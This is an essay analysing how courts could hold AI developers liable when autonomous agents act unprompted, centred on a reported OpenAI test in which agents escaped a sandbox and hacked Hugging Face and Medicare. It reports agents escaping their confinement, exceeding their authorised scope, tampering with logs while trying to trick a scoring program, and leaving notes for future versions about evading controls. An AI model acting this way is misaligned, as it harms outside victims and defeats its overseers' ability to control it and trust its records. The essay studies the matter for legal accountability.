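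By early December 2026, no prosecutor had announced a criminal charge against a developer for something an agent did without direction. At the end of July, Alston & Bird knew of no criminal case under the CFAA about autonomous hacking by AI agents, and the official responses made public since then have taken other forms. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware's Department of Justice also served an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California has brought a civil suit.

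A federal criminal investigation could be under way without the public knowing, since grand juries meet in secret. Prosecutors usually have five years to charge a federal crime, so they have until July 2031.

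## Can a company be guilty when none of its people is?

American and English courts look for a company's guilty mind in an employee or manager, and in the Hugging Face case they would probably not find one. Swiss and Italian courts can convict a company even when nobody can identify the culprit. Some scholars want courts to treat an AI agent's conduct as the company's own, and others would look for the company's intentions in how it organises its work. A few start from the AI agent's own apparent intentions.

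### Treating an agent as an employee

In 2015 a robot at a car plant entered an area it should have stayed out of and killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he had to find some earlier careless act that had led to her death, because he could not just allege that one of the companies had killed her. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, traces his difficulty to a gap in the law. A company acts through its people, so when a machine does harm with nobody directing it, the company has not legally done anything.

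Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would close the gap by applying to software the reasoning that already makes companies liable for what their employees do. A company controls its employees' work, benefits from it and is best placed to correct it, and he thinks the same is true of its software. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), he proposes that a company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's harm as if a human employee had caused it.

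The hospital whose billing agent started inflating claims would clearly meet this test, because it wrote the agent's instructions, could switch the agent off and collected the extra money. Entering the false codes would count as the hospital's own act, as if a clerk had typed them.

The control half of the test depends on the standing power to direct and correct an agent, and OpenAI trained its agents, ran them on its own systems and could shut them down. OpenAI might object that the agents had escaped, but an employer also has no control over a clerk at the moment he robs a customer. OpenAI also wanted the test results, even if the break-in was worthless to it.

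The test is harder to apply when a deployer rents an agent from a developer. The hospital would choose the task and keep the payments, while the developer would control the model's training and collect a fee. Both might count as employers, which would make a developer with a million customers liable for what its agents did for each of them.

Treating the agent as an employee would supply the act but not the guilty mind, whereas a human clerk can supply both. Diamantis had addressed the missing guilty mind in an earlier paper, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He borrows the philosophical thesis that a person's mind includes any outside aid that sufficiently assists thought. In the best-known example, by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man with memory loss writes addresses in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory. They argue that he knows an address even before he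 looks it up. Diamantis proposes that the law should sometimes treat companies as if they "know" what is stored on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide.

Taken literally, this theory would imply that companies know far too much. Records of the Medicare breach presumably sat on OpenAI's systems for weeks before the security team documented it, after a review covering billions of runs, but it would be odd to say that OpenAI knew about the breach all along. The philosophical thesis suggests a sensible limit, because the notebook counts only if the man uses it, and nobody is using a log that nobody opens. With that limit, however, the theory would not cover most of the records a prosecutor would want to use.

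### Can one incident make a pattern?

Diamantis would have courts infer a company's guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, whether people or algorithms produced them. This works well for the hospital. If its agent gets thousands of codes wrong over several months, and nearly all the errors bring in more money, they don't look like honest mistakes, which would also lose the hospital money at times.

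The Hugging Face intrusion was one incident made up of thousands of actions by hundreds of agents. Most of the agents ran on copies of the same model, took the same test and read one another's messages, so their actions are not independent evidence of what OpenAI wanted, even if they look like a pattern. Similarly, if a bank's programmer mistypes a fee and the software overcharges 100,000 customers overnight, the number of victims is evidence of how much harm the typo did, but not of what the bank intended. If many customers then complain and the bank leaves the fee unchanged for a year, a court can fairly conclude that the bank is willing to keep the money.

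A company's chance to respond therefore matters more than the number of harmful acts. Before July, OpenAI staff had seen agents escape their confinement more than once. That is a pattern of a kind, but there is no evidence that staff had noticed an attack on an outsider. A similar intrusion next year would support a much stronger inference.

Even with a clear pattern, Diamantis's approach could convict a company of an intentional crime although it took every reasonable precaution. His proposals offer the fair reply that American companies are already liable for employees who disobey them, and that if software were exempt, a company could reduce its liability by replacing clerks with algorithms. Diamantis reports that some companies have noticed this and are automating quickly. The reply is a convincing reason to make companies pay for the damage, but a weaker reason to convict them, because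 when a disobedient employee commits a crime, at least one person has chosen to break the law.

### Reading a company's mind from its systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, looks for a company's state of mind in its systems, policies and practices rather than in the harm it has caused. Her model is called systems intentionality. In *Catching the corporate conscience*, she reasons that a company has no brain or memory, so it needs systems to make a changing staff act consistently, and that people set up systems for a purpose.

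She compares a company's system to a recipe. A cook who says she is baking a cake but produces pancakes may have made a mistake the first few times. If she keeps following the same steps and starts selling them, she means to make pancakes. It does not matter whether she or a food processor beats the eggs, or what her assistant is thinking while he helps.

Different crimes require different states of mind, and Bant explains how a system can show each of them.

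| State of mind | What shows it on Bant's model | Application to the Hugging Face test |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to act | The company adopted the system and ran it | OpenAI meant to run the test |
| Intention to cause a result | The system is apt to produce the result and always or usually does | Doubtful, since most of the tens of thousands of agents running at the time did not join the attack |
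| Knowledge | The system could not work as designed unless the company knew its main features | OpenAI knew that it had reduced the safeguards, but the test did not depend on anyone knowing about an attack |
| Recklessness | The risk was obvious from the system, or harm kept recurring, and the company unreasonably carried on | Arguable, since agents had already reached the internet and testing continued |

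Bant and Diamantis reach similar results, but Bant infers a company's intention from its system. She treats a pattern of behaviour as neutral about intention, and as evidence only that a system may have produced it. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, also makes it harder for a company to plead accident. She argues that a system seldom runs according to its terms by luck, so the company should have to prove a mistake, and that this will be hard if the system has run only once. That may be reasonable in a civil case, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that the prosecution must prove guilt in a criminal trial.

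An AI agent chooses many of its own steps, so it can be harder than with ordinary automation to tell whether a system failed or worked as the company set it up. Bant's statement that "code has no autonomy in decision-making" fairly describes a billing program whose designers fixed every step, but it fits an agent less well. OpenAI could say that its system was a hacking test in a sealed environment, and that it failed when the agents got out. A prosecutor could say that the system was a hacking test with an insecure sandbox and the monitoring software left off, and that it ran exactly as OpenAI had set it up.

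Much therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the system, and a critic could say that a prosecutor will always choose the description that makes the company look guilty. Bant answers that courts should go by what a company actually does, whatever its formal policies promise, and treat default settings and missing steps as choices. Australian judges have done this in consumer cases, examining sales scripts, staff bonuses and refund terms. On the Hugging Face facts, her approach favours the prosecutor's description, but even that description shows recklessness better than intention, so the prosecutor would still be unable to prove the main US hacking offences.

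### What the High Court of Australia decided

Systems intentionality gained influence through a case about Productivity Partners, a college offering vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. The college knew that some of the people being signed up did not understand what they were joining or were unsuited to it. Its safeguards were a telephone call to check on new students and a procedure for withdrawing, before the fees fell due, those who had not taken part. The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) records that the college changed its enrolment process to remove these safeguards, which allowed it to claim fees for students who should not have been enrolled.

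The consumer regulator sued the college for unconscionable conduct, which is roughly business behaviour so unfair that it offends good conscience. It also sued Blake Wills, the college's acting chief executive for part of the period. Both lost, and the High Court dismissed their appeals, as Hearsay's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* reports.

Justice Gordon adopted Bant's approach and wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Justice Edelman's related view expressly covers automated processes if the company built the system "with the authority of senior persons controlling the company". Bant thinks that wording is too narrow if it means formal approval, because executives could then escape by staying ignorant of a long-standing practice.

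It is less clear how many of the seven judges agreed. According to Cheong's *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported Gordon's reasoning, which would make four judges, counting Gordon and Edelman. Bant says only that their support is "arguable" and calls the court's endorsement of her model partial and constrained. LSJ, a journal for lawyers in New South Wales, is similarly cautious, saying that a court may attribute intentions to a company directly from its systems "in an appropriate case".

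The case against the college was also easier to make than one against an AI developer would be, because the college removed safeguards against a risk it knew about and profited from the result. In Melbourne Law School's *Corporate wrongdoers more likely to face justice*, Bant says the decision catches companies with a business model that "preys on people". The courts also found that someone at the college, Wills, was knowingly involved, so they did not have to decide how to treat a company in which nobody knew what was going on.

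The judges also did not have to decide anything about crime, since unconscionable conduct is a civil wrong. Bant (2024), in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, reads Gordon and Edelman as setting out general theories that arguably apply in criminal law too. They did write in general terms, and a judge in a state criminal case could adopt their reasoning. English judges may be moving the same way. Cheong finds implicit systems reasoning in their decisions on parent companies' duties, but those are negligence cases. For most Australian federal offences, a judge would have to start with Parliament's own rules about whose state of mind counts.

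### Australia's corporate culture provisions

Part 2.5 of the *Criminal Code Act 1995* already contains an idea much like Bant's. Under section 12.3, a company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Prosecutors can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or by showing that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or merely that it failed to maintain one that required compliance. "Culture" includes the practices of the part of the company where the events took place, so a prosecutor could focus on one testing team.

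The provision on failing to maintain a culture of compliance might be the most promising rule in any jurisdiction for a case like the Medicare breach. The main federal offence of unauthorised access requires that the defendant intend to cause the access and know it is unauthorised. According to an email from OpenAI quoted by Information Age, the model got the server to carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of the internal program files and created a small test file. Prosecutors would need an act by an employee, officer or agent in the legal sense. Starting the AI agent might be enough, because under the Code a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. Prosecutors could then argue that a company that ran powerful AI agents without monitoring them failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with hacking law.

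OpenAI could answer that section 12.3 is about permitting an offence, and that there was nothing to permit if nobody committed one. The section's wording gives this answer some support. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020) put forward two options for changing the section. Under one, the company would need to have permitted only the "relevant physical element", meaning the act itself. But that option, as drafted, would also have repealed the provision on failing to maintain a culture of compliance. Neither change had been made when Legal 500 (2025) described the law in September 2025.

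A company might also object that "culture" is too vague a basis for a conviction. The definition makes the term a little less vague, because it refers to rules and practices that witnesses can describe, but prosecutors have hardly used it. AICD, the Australian directors' institute, wrote during the review that in more than two decades nobody had successfully used poor culture to prove a company's guilty state of mind. An article on JD Supra, a legal news site, says the Commission knew of only one case in which anyone had relied on the provisions. This is partly because most of the statutes the Commission examined exclude Part 2.5 and rely instead on the state of mind of a director, employee or agent. The hacking offences are in the Code itself, so that obstacle would not arise for OpenAI.

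### What followed the Australian breaches

The Australian government at first suggested that it might prosecute OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Combs (2026) carried a firmer headline, *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says*.

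By November, discussion had turned to new laws. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government accepted 18 recommendations from the review, including one for officials to consider criminal penalties for serious regulatory breaches and a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

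The government has kept the review's findings secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether its lawyers considered the corporate culture provisions. The lawyers may have had good reasons not to use the provisions. Albanese called the direct consequences of the breach "minor", and a test case on a provision with almost no history would have been slow and uncertain. Legislation planned for 2027 would include a regulator with the power to seek significant penalties.

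### When nobody can identify the culprit

Switzerland and Italy both allow a company to be convicted even if no individual offender is identified. Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code, in force since 2003, applies when somebody commits a crime in the course of a company's business and it is "not possible to attribute this act to any specific natural person" because of "the inadequate organisation of the undertaking". The crime is then attributed to the company, which can be fined up to 5 million francs.

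Under Article 8 of Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001, a company remains liable even if the offender "has not been identified" or is "not imputable", an Italian term for someone who cannot bear criminal responsibility, such as a young child. The company also remains liable if the individual's offence has lapsed through the passage of time or for most other reasons. The decree covers only listed crimes, which include hacking. The crime must also have been in the company's interest or to its advantage, and a company can defend itself by showing that it had an effective compliance programme.

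These rules would help if, for example, twelve employees shared one login and one of them told an agent to steal a rival's customer list. The logs would show a criminal instruction but not who typed it. A Swiss court could convict the company because its poor record-keeping made it impossible to identify the culprit, and an Italian court could do so without asking why the culprit was unknown.

Both countries' rules deal with crimes committed by an unknown person, and hacking is a crime in both only if it is intentional. In the Hugging Face case, there is no unknown culprit, because OpenAI presumably knows who started the test, and that person did not intend a break-in. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court applied the requirement of an underlying crime strictly in 2016, when it upheld the acquittal of PostFinance, the post office's bank, over a cash withdrawal of 4.6 million francs. The bank could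 not be held liable because prosecutors had not proved that anyone there had committed money laundering.

An Italian prosecutor might argue that the AI agent is an offender who is "not imputable". The argument is ingenious but probably wrong, because another article of the decree requires the offender to be a person who manages the company or works under its direction.

Critics also object that under the Swiss rule a company may be convicted of, say, fraud when all it did was keep bad records. Defenders usually reply that the fine punishes the disorganisation, and that without it a company would profit from making its staff untraceable. That defence is reasonable where somebody did commit fraud, but it would not justify convicting a badly organised company where nobody did.

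Neither country appears to publish the figures needed to calculate a success rate, and Switzerland began entering companies in its criminal register only in 2023. There are very few published convictions under the Swiss unknown-culprit rule. The better-known Swiss cases rely on the second paragraph of Article 102, which makes a company liable for inadequate precautions against certain crimes, whether or not anyone can identify the offender. Those crimes include bribery and money laundering, but not hacking. In 2011, a subsidiary of the engineering group Alstom was fined 2.5 million francs under this paragraph for failing to prevent bribery and had to give up about 36 million more. Italian prosecutors use Decree 231 much more often, but usually when the suspected offender has been identified. Article 8 then matters mainly when the case against that person collapses, for example because the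 limitation period has expired.

### Starting from the agent's own intentions

OpenAI's agents behaved as if they had intentions of their own. Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who write about law and AI, favour a functional view of intent, which looks at how a system behaves. A court need not ask whether the system experiences anything, and companies do not experience anything either. But even if the agents intended the break-in, somebody would still have to explain why their intention should count as OpenAI's. Diamantis's employment test could supply that link. Without something like it, the guilt would stay with the agents, which a court cannot try.

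Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang use the agent's behaviour only as evidence about the people behind it. Under their framework, Operational Agency, a court would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a measure of care. The court would then map how the developer, the deployer and the user each contributed, and divide the blame among them.

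But an agent's determination may be little evidence of what its maker wanted. A guard dog that chases a postman down three streets clearly has a goal, but its owner may have wanted it to stay in the yard. Supporters could answer that an agent's behaviour partly reflects how it was trained. If the owner rewarded the dog whenever it bit someone, we can infer a good deal about her from the chase, and if a developer rewarded its models for getting answers by any route, it is partly responsible for the break-in. This is a good argument for finding negligence and perhaps recklessness, but it does not establish intention.

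Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider punishing the AI itself in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focus on harms that would be crimes if a person had caused them but that nobody can trace to any person's blameworthy conduct. By convicting an AI, a court could tell the victims that what happened to them was wrong, and the prospect of losing a valuable system might make developers more careful. They don't think an AI's lack of a human mind rules out punishment, because the law already punishes companies.

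Still, as Diamantis notes, Abbott and Sarch ultimately reject punishing AI, because it would require burdensome changes to the law and might encourage claims that AI systems have rights. Diamantis shares the worry about rights, and asks whether algorithms that counted as people could sue their makers. Abbott and Sarch prefer more modest reforms, such as broader civil liability, new offences for people who build or run AI carelessly, and a designated human who answers for each system.

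*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, begins with the practical problem of identifying which agent did the harm, which is hard because agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish. It proposes corporations that people own and AI systems run. Such a corporation could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, so a victim would have a defendant with assets and an owner to trace.

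An owner could put a risky agent into a corporation with almost no money, as owners sometimes do with risky businesses. Lawmakers could respond by requiring minimum capital or insurance. Incorporation would suit an agent that trades with strangers for years much better than it would suit hundreds of agents in an internal test, which no developer would incorporate.

The Swiss and Italian rules and Australia's corporate culture provisions are criminal law in force. High Court judges have supported systems intentionality in a civil case, but no court is known to have convicted a company based on it. Diamantis's employment test and extended corporate mind are still proposals, as are Operational Agency, criminal punishment of AI systems, and AI-run corporations like those described in *How to Count AIs*.

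## How could anyone prove what a company knew or intended?

Most of the evidence will come from the company's own records, whether a court looks for one guilty employee or, as Bant suggests, for a guilty system. In a case about AI agents, these records mainly show what the agents did, but a court would need to know what people at the company noticed and when.

### What each kind of record can prove

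| Record | What it can help to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent logs and transcripts | What the agents did, and when somebody could have noticed | Whether anybody read them |
| Alerts, with a record of who opened them | That a particular person knew of a particular event | Whether that person understood it |
| Internal warnings | That the recipient was aware of a risk, as recklessness requires | Whether the warning was about this kind of harm |
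| Risk assessments | Which dangers the company foresaw, and how likely it thought they were | Whether the people in charge read or believed the assessment |
| Sign-offs for reduced safeguards | That someone with authority chose to run the test with less protection | Whether that person relied on some other safeguard |
| Earlier incidents | That the harm was foreseeable and, if staff knew of them in time, recklessness | Whether they were similar enough |
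| Published safety frameworks | Which risks the company recognised and what precautions it thought necessary | What staff did in practice |

Proving intention would usually take further evidence, such as an instruction to attack, or a message from somebody who knew what the agents were doing and wanted them to carry on.

The same type of record can be weak or strong evidence depending on its wording. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert on 27 June and decided that the test could continue. If the alert showed only unusual network traffic and an engineer dismissed it as a false alarm, the record is evidence of carelessness at most. If the alert showed that agents had reached the internet, and a manager replied that the test had to finish by Friday, a prosecutor could use the record to argue that the manager was reckless.

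Agent transcripts look more incriminating than they are. One agent described its attack as outside the intended scope, which is good evidence that the model could recognise the limit but not evidence that a person knew the agent was crossing it. According to Greenblatt, the agents also tried to tamper with logs while trying to trick the test's scoring program. Logs therefore need to be checked against other records, such as Hugging Face's.

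A warning helps prove what a company knew only if it was about the kind of harm that occurred. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of having "ignored internal and external safety warnings" about ChatGPT. If those warnings were about children talking to a chatbot, they would not help prove that anyone expected agents to break into a server.

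OpenAI has said it relaxed its safeguards, so a claimant would mainly want to know who approved this and what they had been told. Someone who approved it because they believed the sandbox had no internet access would have a good answer to a charge of recklessness, unless they had heard that agents got out in May.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* emphasizes OpenAI's public statements. According to the complaint, OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and told the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure sandboxes, but did not follow its own internal policies. American courts generally let jurors treat a breach of a company's own rules as evidence of negligence but not as proof of it, partly because companies would write weaker rules if a breach were proof.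 OpenAI's public statements are weaker evidence of recklessness, since a person can take a danger seriously and sincerely believe that it is under control.

### More than 80 incidents and 27 disclosures

The complaint, filed on 16 November, says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint also says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that outside researchers had also found fewer incidents than the 80-plus in the complaint. California makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning its lawyers believe them but have yet to prove them.

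In a negligence case, the 80 incidents would help to show that an attack like the one on Hugging Face was foreseeable, if enough of them happened before July. Incidents that OpenAI had overlooked could count too, if a careful company would have found them. OpenAI could reply that such incidents were extremely rare. Its retrospective review covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age, and 80 incidents in even one billion runs would be about one in 12 million. The share of runs involved would be somewhat higher, because one incident can involve hundreds of runs. A small risk can also justify a precaution if the possible harm is serious and the precaution is easy to take, and OpenAI already had the monitoring software but left it off.

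To prove recklessness, a lawyer would need to establish when each incident happened and when somebody at OpenAI learned of it. The Medicare breach took place three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the earliest known internal record of it is from August, so it isn't evidence of what staff knew in July. A team saw agents on the internet in late May, which is much better evidence. Once a court discards every incident that OpenAI discovered after the attack, only a handful of the 80 may be left. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, but only an ignored sign would point to recklessness.

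The count is almost no evidence of intent, because 80 accidents can happen without anyone planning them. The case would be different if OpenAI had left a security hole open to get something it wanted from the escapes. The complaint uses the word "knowingly", but only in accusing OpenAI of developing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

The 53 or more incidents that OpenAI had not published matter mainly to California's separate claim that the company misled the public. Withholding them can suggest a guilty conscience, but there are also innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used a narrower definition of an incident in public, may still have been investigating some of them, or may have wanted to avoid revealing a weakness that a victim had not yet fixed. A court would need the full list to choose between these explanations, and California says OpenAI has refused to provide detailed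 information about it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This could help OpenAI against a negligence claim if other companies took the same precautions and had the same trouble. But common practice is not a complete defence in American law. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the forecast, even though most tug owners did not supply them. Pusateri's answer also makes it harder to call the problem unforeseeable, although the labs identified much of it only after July.

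OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack days later is a good defence to a crime that requires knowledge, but California uses it to argue that the company's monitoring had "alarming gaps".

### Who holds the evidence?

OpenAI holds almost all of the evidence, and outsiders have tried several ways to get it. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to keep every record of the incident. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request specifically covered any notes that the agent had left "for future versions of itself" on escaping OpenAI's controls. The main use of a preservation letter is to stop a company from routinely deleting logs and later saying that it did not know anyone would want them. The letter does not entitle the states to see the records. If a company deliberately destroys electronic evidence to keep it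 from an opponent, a US federal court can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company.

The states had little information at that stage. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. The difference could affect which laws apply, since many consumer and product rules cover only what a company puts on the market.

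A subpoena is stronger, because a court can enforce it. California served one on OpenAI at the end of September. The state says it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Now that California has sued, it can also use civil discovery, which lets each side in an American lawsuit demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The engineers who handled the June alert could then have to explain what they thought it meant.

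Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman in September with 16 questions and asked for documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Kapko adds that Hawley wanted detailed internal communications and the reasoning behind the leadership's decisions by 1 October. These are the right things to ask for to find out what the company's leaders knew. But a company can ignore a senator's letter unless the committee issues a subpoena.

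Most of what the public knows comes from voluntary reports. OpenAI published its own report and hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details. But the outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the report.

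The limits on what the investigators studied are a bigger problem. They spent six days at OpenAI, and Fortune reports that the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excludes the agents seen on the internet in May and the alert in June, which are the best evidence of what staff knew before the attack. The investigators also focused on how the agents behaved, so their report is far more useful for reconstructing the attack than for judging the people who ran the test.

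METR wants future investigators to have much more access. One of its proposals, according to The Decoder, is to let them search training data with AI classifiers to see how often similar incidents occurred. This could test Salib's guess that agents were attempting such things all the time. Even if he is right, someone would still have to show that staff had noticed the attempts.

Legal privilege also lets companies withhold some evidence. It protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, and American law also protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. It does not protect the underlying facts, so an engineer cannot refuse to say whether she read an alert merely because she later discussed it with a lawyer. Companies often have their lawyers commission the technical investigation of a data breach in the hope that privilege will cover it. In 2020 a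 federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over such a report, because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. In 2024 Australian judges rejected a similar privilege claim by the telecoms company Optus.

### What late notice shows

OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach and another 29 to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew of the breach before the team documented it. The team did know during the next 29 days, so that delay is evidence of how OpenAI treated a victim after discovering the breach. It could increase a penalty or show that the company broke a duty to notify, if one applied, but it does not show that anyone knew of the break-in while it was happening.

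Evidence can also be lost when victims are notified late. They need their own logs to check an intruder's account of what it took, and many organisations keep logs for only a few weeks or months. OpenAI offered Services Australia evidence to support its assurance about patients' records, but an agency that first hears of a breach after 12 weeks may have to rely more on such assurances.

The government was also slow: after OpenAI's email, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber-security coordinator. Outsiders know this because a senator asked for the correspondence, and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. OpenAI's internal messages from the four weeks before its email would be more revealing, but parliament has not published any.

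### Reasons not to look

If liability depends on what a company knew, it can reduce its liability by knowing less. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it reviewed its past test runs. A competitor that reviewed none would have had nothing to disclose and could honestly have told a court that it knew of no such incidents. California's figure of 80 likewise exists only because OpenAI looked for them.

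Criminal law usually deals with a company's lack of knowledge through the doctrine of wilful blindness, but that doctrine does not cover a company that never suspected a problem. Negligence works better here, because a court can find that a careful company would have checked. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If the researchers said so before July, the company can hardly argue that nobody had thought of such monitoring.

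Lawmakers can also make record-keeping compulsory. Airlines must fly with flight recorders, so they cannot avoid creating awkward evidence, and banks must keep records of their customers' transactions. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Those rules have not yet taken effect, as Axios notes, and they probably would not cover a research test inside a laboratory. A logging duty works best with a duty to monitor, because logging does not guarantee that anyone reads the logs.

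### Reasons not to write things down

A company that does look for dangers creates evidence against itself. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes how developers routinely "red-team" their models, trying to provoke harmful behaviour so that they can fix it. Every problem they find leaves a dated record that the developer knew about it. If the harm later occurs, a claimant's lawyer will show that record to the jury, so a cautious company lawyer may advise engineers to raise concerns by telephone rather than in writing. The paper favours neither broad immunity nor broad liability. It advises courts to consider how liability affects technical choices, and although it is about harmful speech, that advice applies here too.

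Good records also protect a company. If a developer finds a weakness, writes it down and repairs it, the file shows that it took care, and having no risk assessment for a hacking test would look worse than having an imperfect one. American courts also generally refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. These protections are incomplete because a large developer may record thousands of possible dangers and can't fix them all at once. After an accident, the danger that came true will look obvious, and jurors may not appreciate how many similar warnings came to nothing.

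Credit for disclosure can change the incentive more directly. The US Justice Department normally declines to prosecute a company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates fully and puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional rule violation to a NASA scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. AI developers have no protection this dependable, since the Justice Department's policy is of little use to a company that has committed no crime, and it does not bind the states or private claimants. California drew on OpenAI's disclosures in its complaint, and other developers may conclude it's safer to publish less. Regulators could reduce that risk by promising lower penalties for incidents a company reports within days and keeping full penalties for those it hides.

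### Inferring fault from the event

Sometimes a court does not need the company's records. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without the car's data. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The classic case is *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. He could not say who had dropped it or how, but the court accepted the fall itself as evidence of negligence, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

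The claimant must generally show that such an accident does not ordinarily happen without negligence and that the defendant controlled whatever caused it. In California, the defendant must then produce some evidence that it was careful. If it does, the claimant must still persuade the court that the defendant was negligent. This is fair when the defendant has the logs and the victim's only evidence is a broken server.

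Running a red light is an easy case because everyone knows what a careful driver does. It is harder to say whether agents ordinarily escape from a sandbox only when someone has been careless. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw, and even careful companies have such flaws. The duration of the attack on Hugging Face may be stronger evidence of carelessness than the escape. A company that runs a hacking test with ordinary care would probably notice within two and a half days that hundreds of its agents were attacking somebody else. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out that norms for AI safety are still emerging, which makes negligence harder to prove. That uncertainty also makes courts slower to infer negligence.

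The inference also supports a finding of negligence but not of intent, because nobody can tell from a falling barrel whether someone wanted it to fall. In criminal cases, jurors may infer intent from what a person did, but in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell them that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their actions. Legislatures have more freedom to shift the burden of proof, as the EU has done in its product liability rules and the UK in its failure-to-prevent offences.

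### Putting a number on corporate knowledge

Diamantis's idea that a company's mind extends to its servers raises the question of which stored facts the company should count as knowing. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, answers with a formula. A company's knowledge of a fact is scored from 0 to 1 by multiplying how quickly it can find the fact by how reliable its method is:

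score = 1 / (1 + search time / reference time) × (1 − error rate)

The reference time is the delay a court would consider a sensible benchmark for the case. The error rate combines the chances of retrieving the wrong material, of an AI system summarising material wrongly and of a check missing the mistake. The company "knows" the fact if its score reaches a threshold. If it has several ways of finding the fact, the best score counts.

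Suppose a court set a reference time of one hour and a threshold of 0.7, and a developer could find out in six minutes whether its agents had reached the internet, using a method that is right 81% of the time. The speed part of the formula would be about 0.91 and the score about 0.74, so the developer would count as knowing. If the same search took nine hours, the score would fall to about 0.08 and the developer would not count as knowing. This matches the sensible intuition that ignorance is a weaker excuse when the answer is quick to find.

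But the result depends heavily on numbers somebody has to choose. If the reference time were six minutes instead of an hour, the first developer's score would drop to about 0.41, and the developer would no longer count as knowing. The basic formula also assumes that errors at each stage are independent, which is doubtful if the same AI model writes a summary and then checks it. Perrier recommends measuring the combined error in such cases. He has illustrated the framework only with toy simulations, so nobody yet knows how it would work on a real company's records.

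A more basic objection is that the formula measures what a company could find out if somebody asked, not what anybody there knew. That is close to the negligence question of what the company ought to have known. The formula would also revive the incentive not to look, because the law would treat a company as knowing more if it bought a better search system. Perrier suggests that avoiding a fast and easy query could be evidence of wilful blindness, but that is true only if somebody already suspected the answer.

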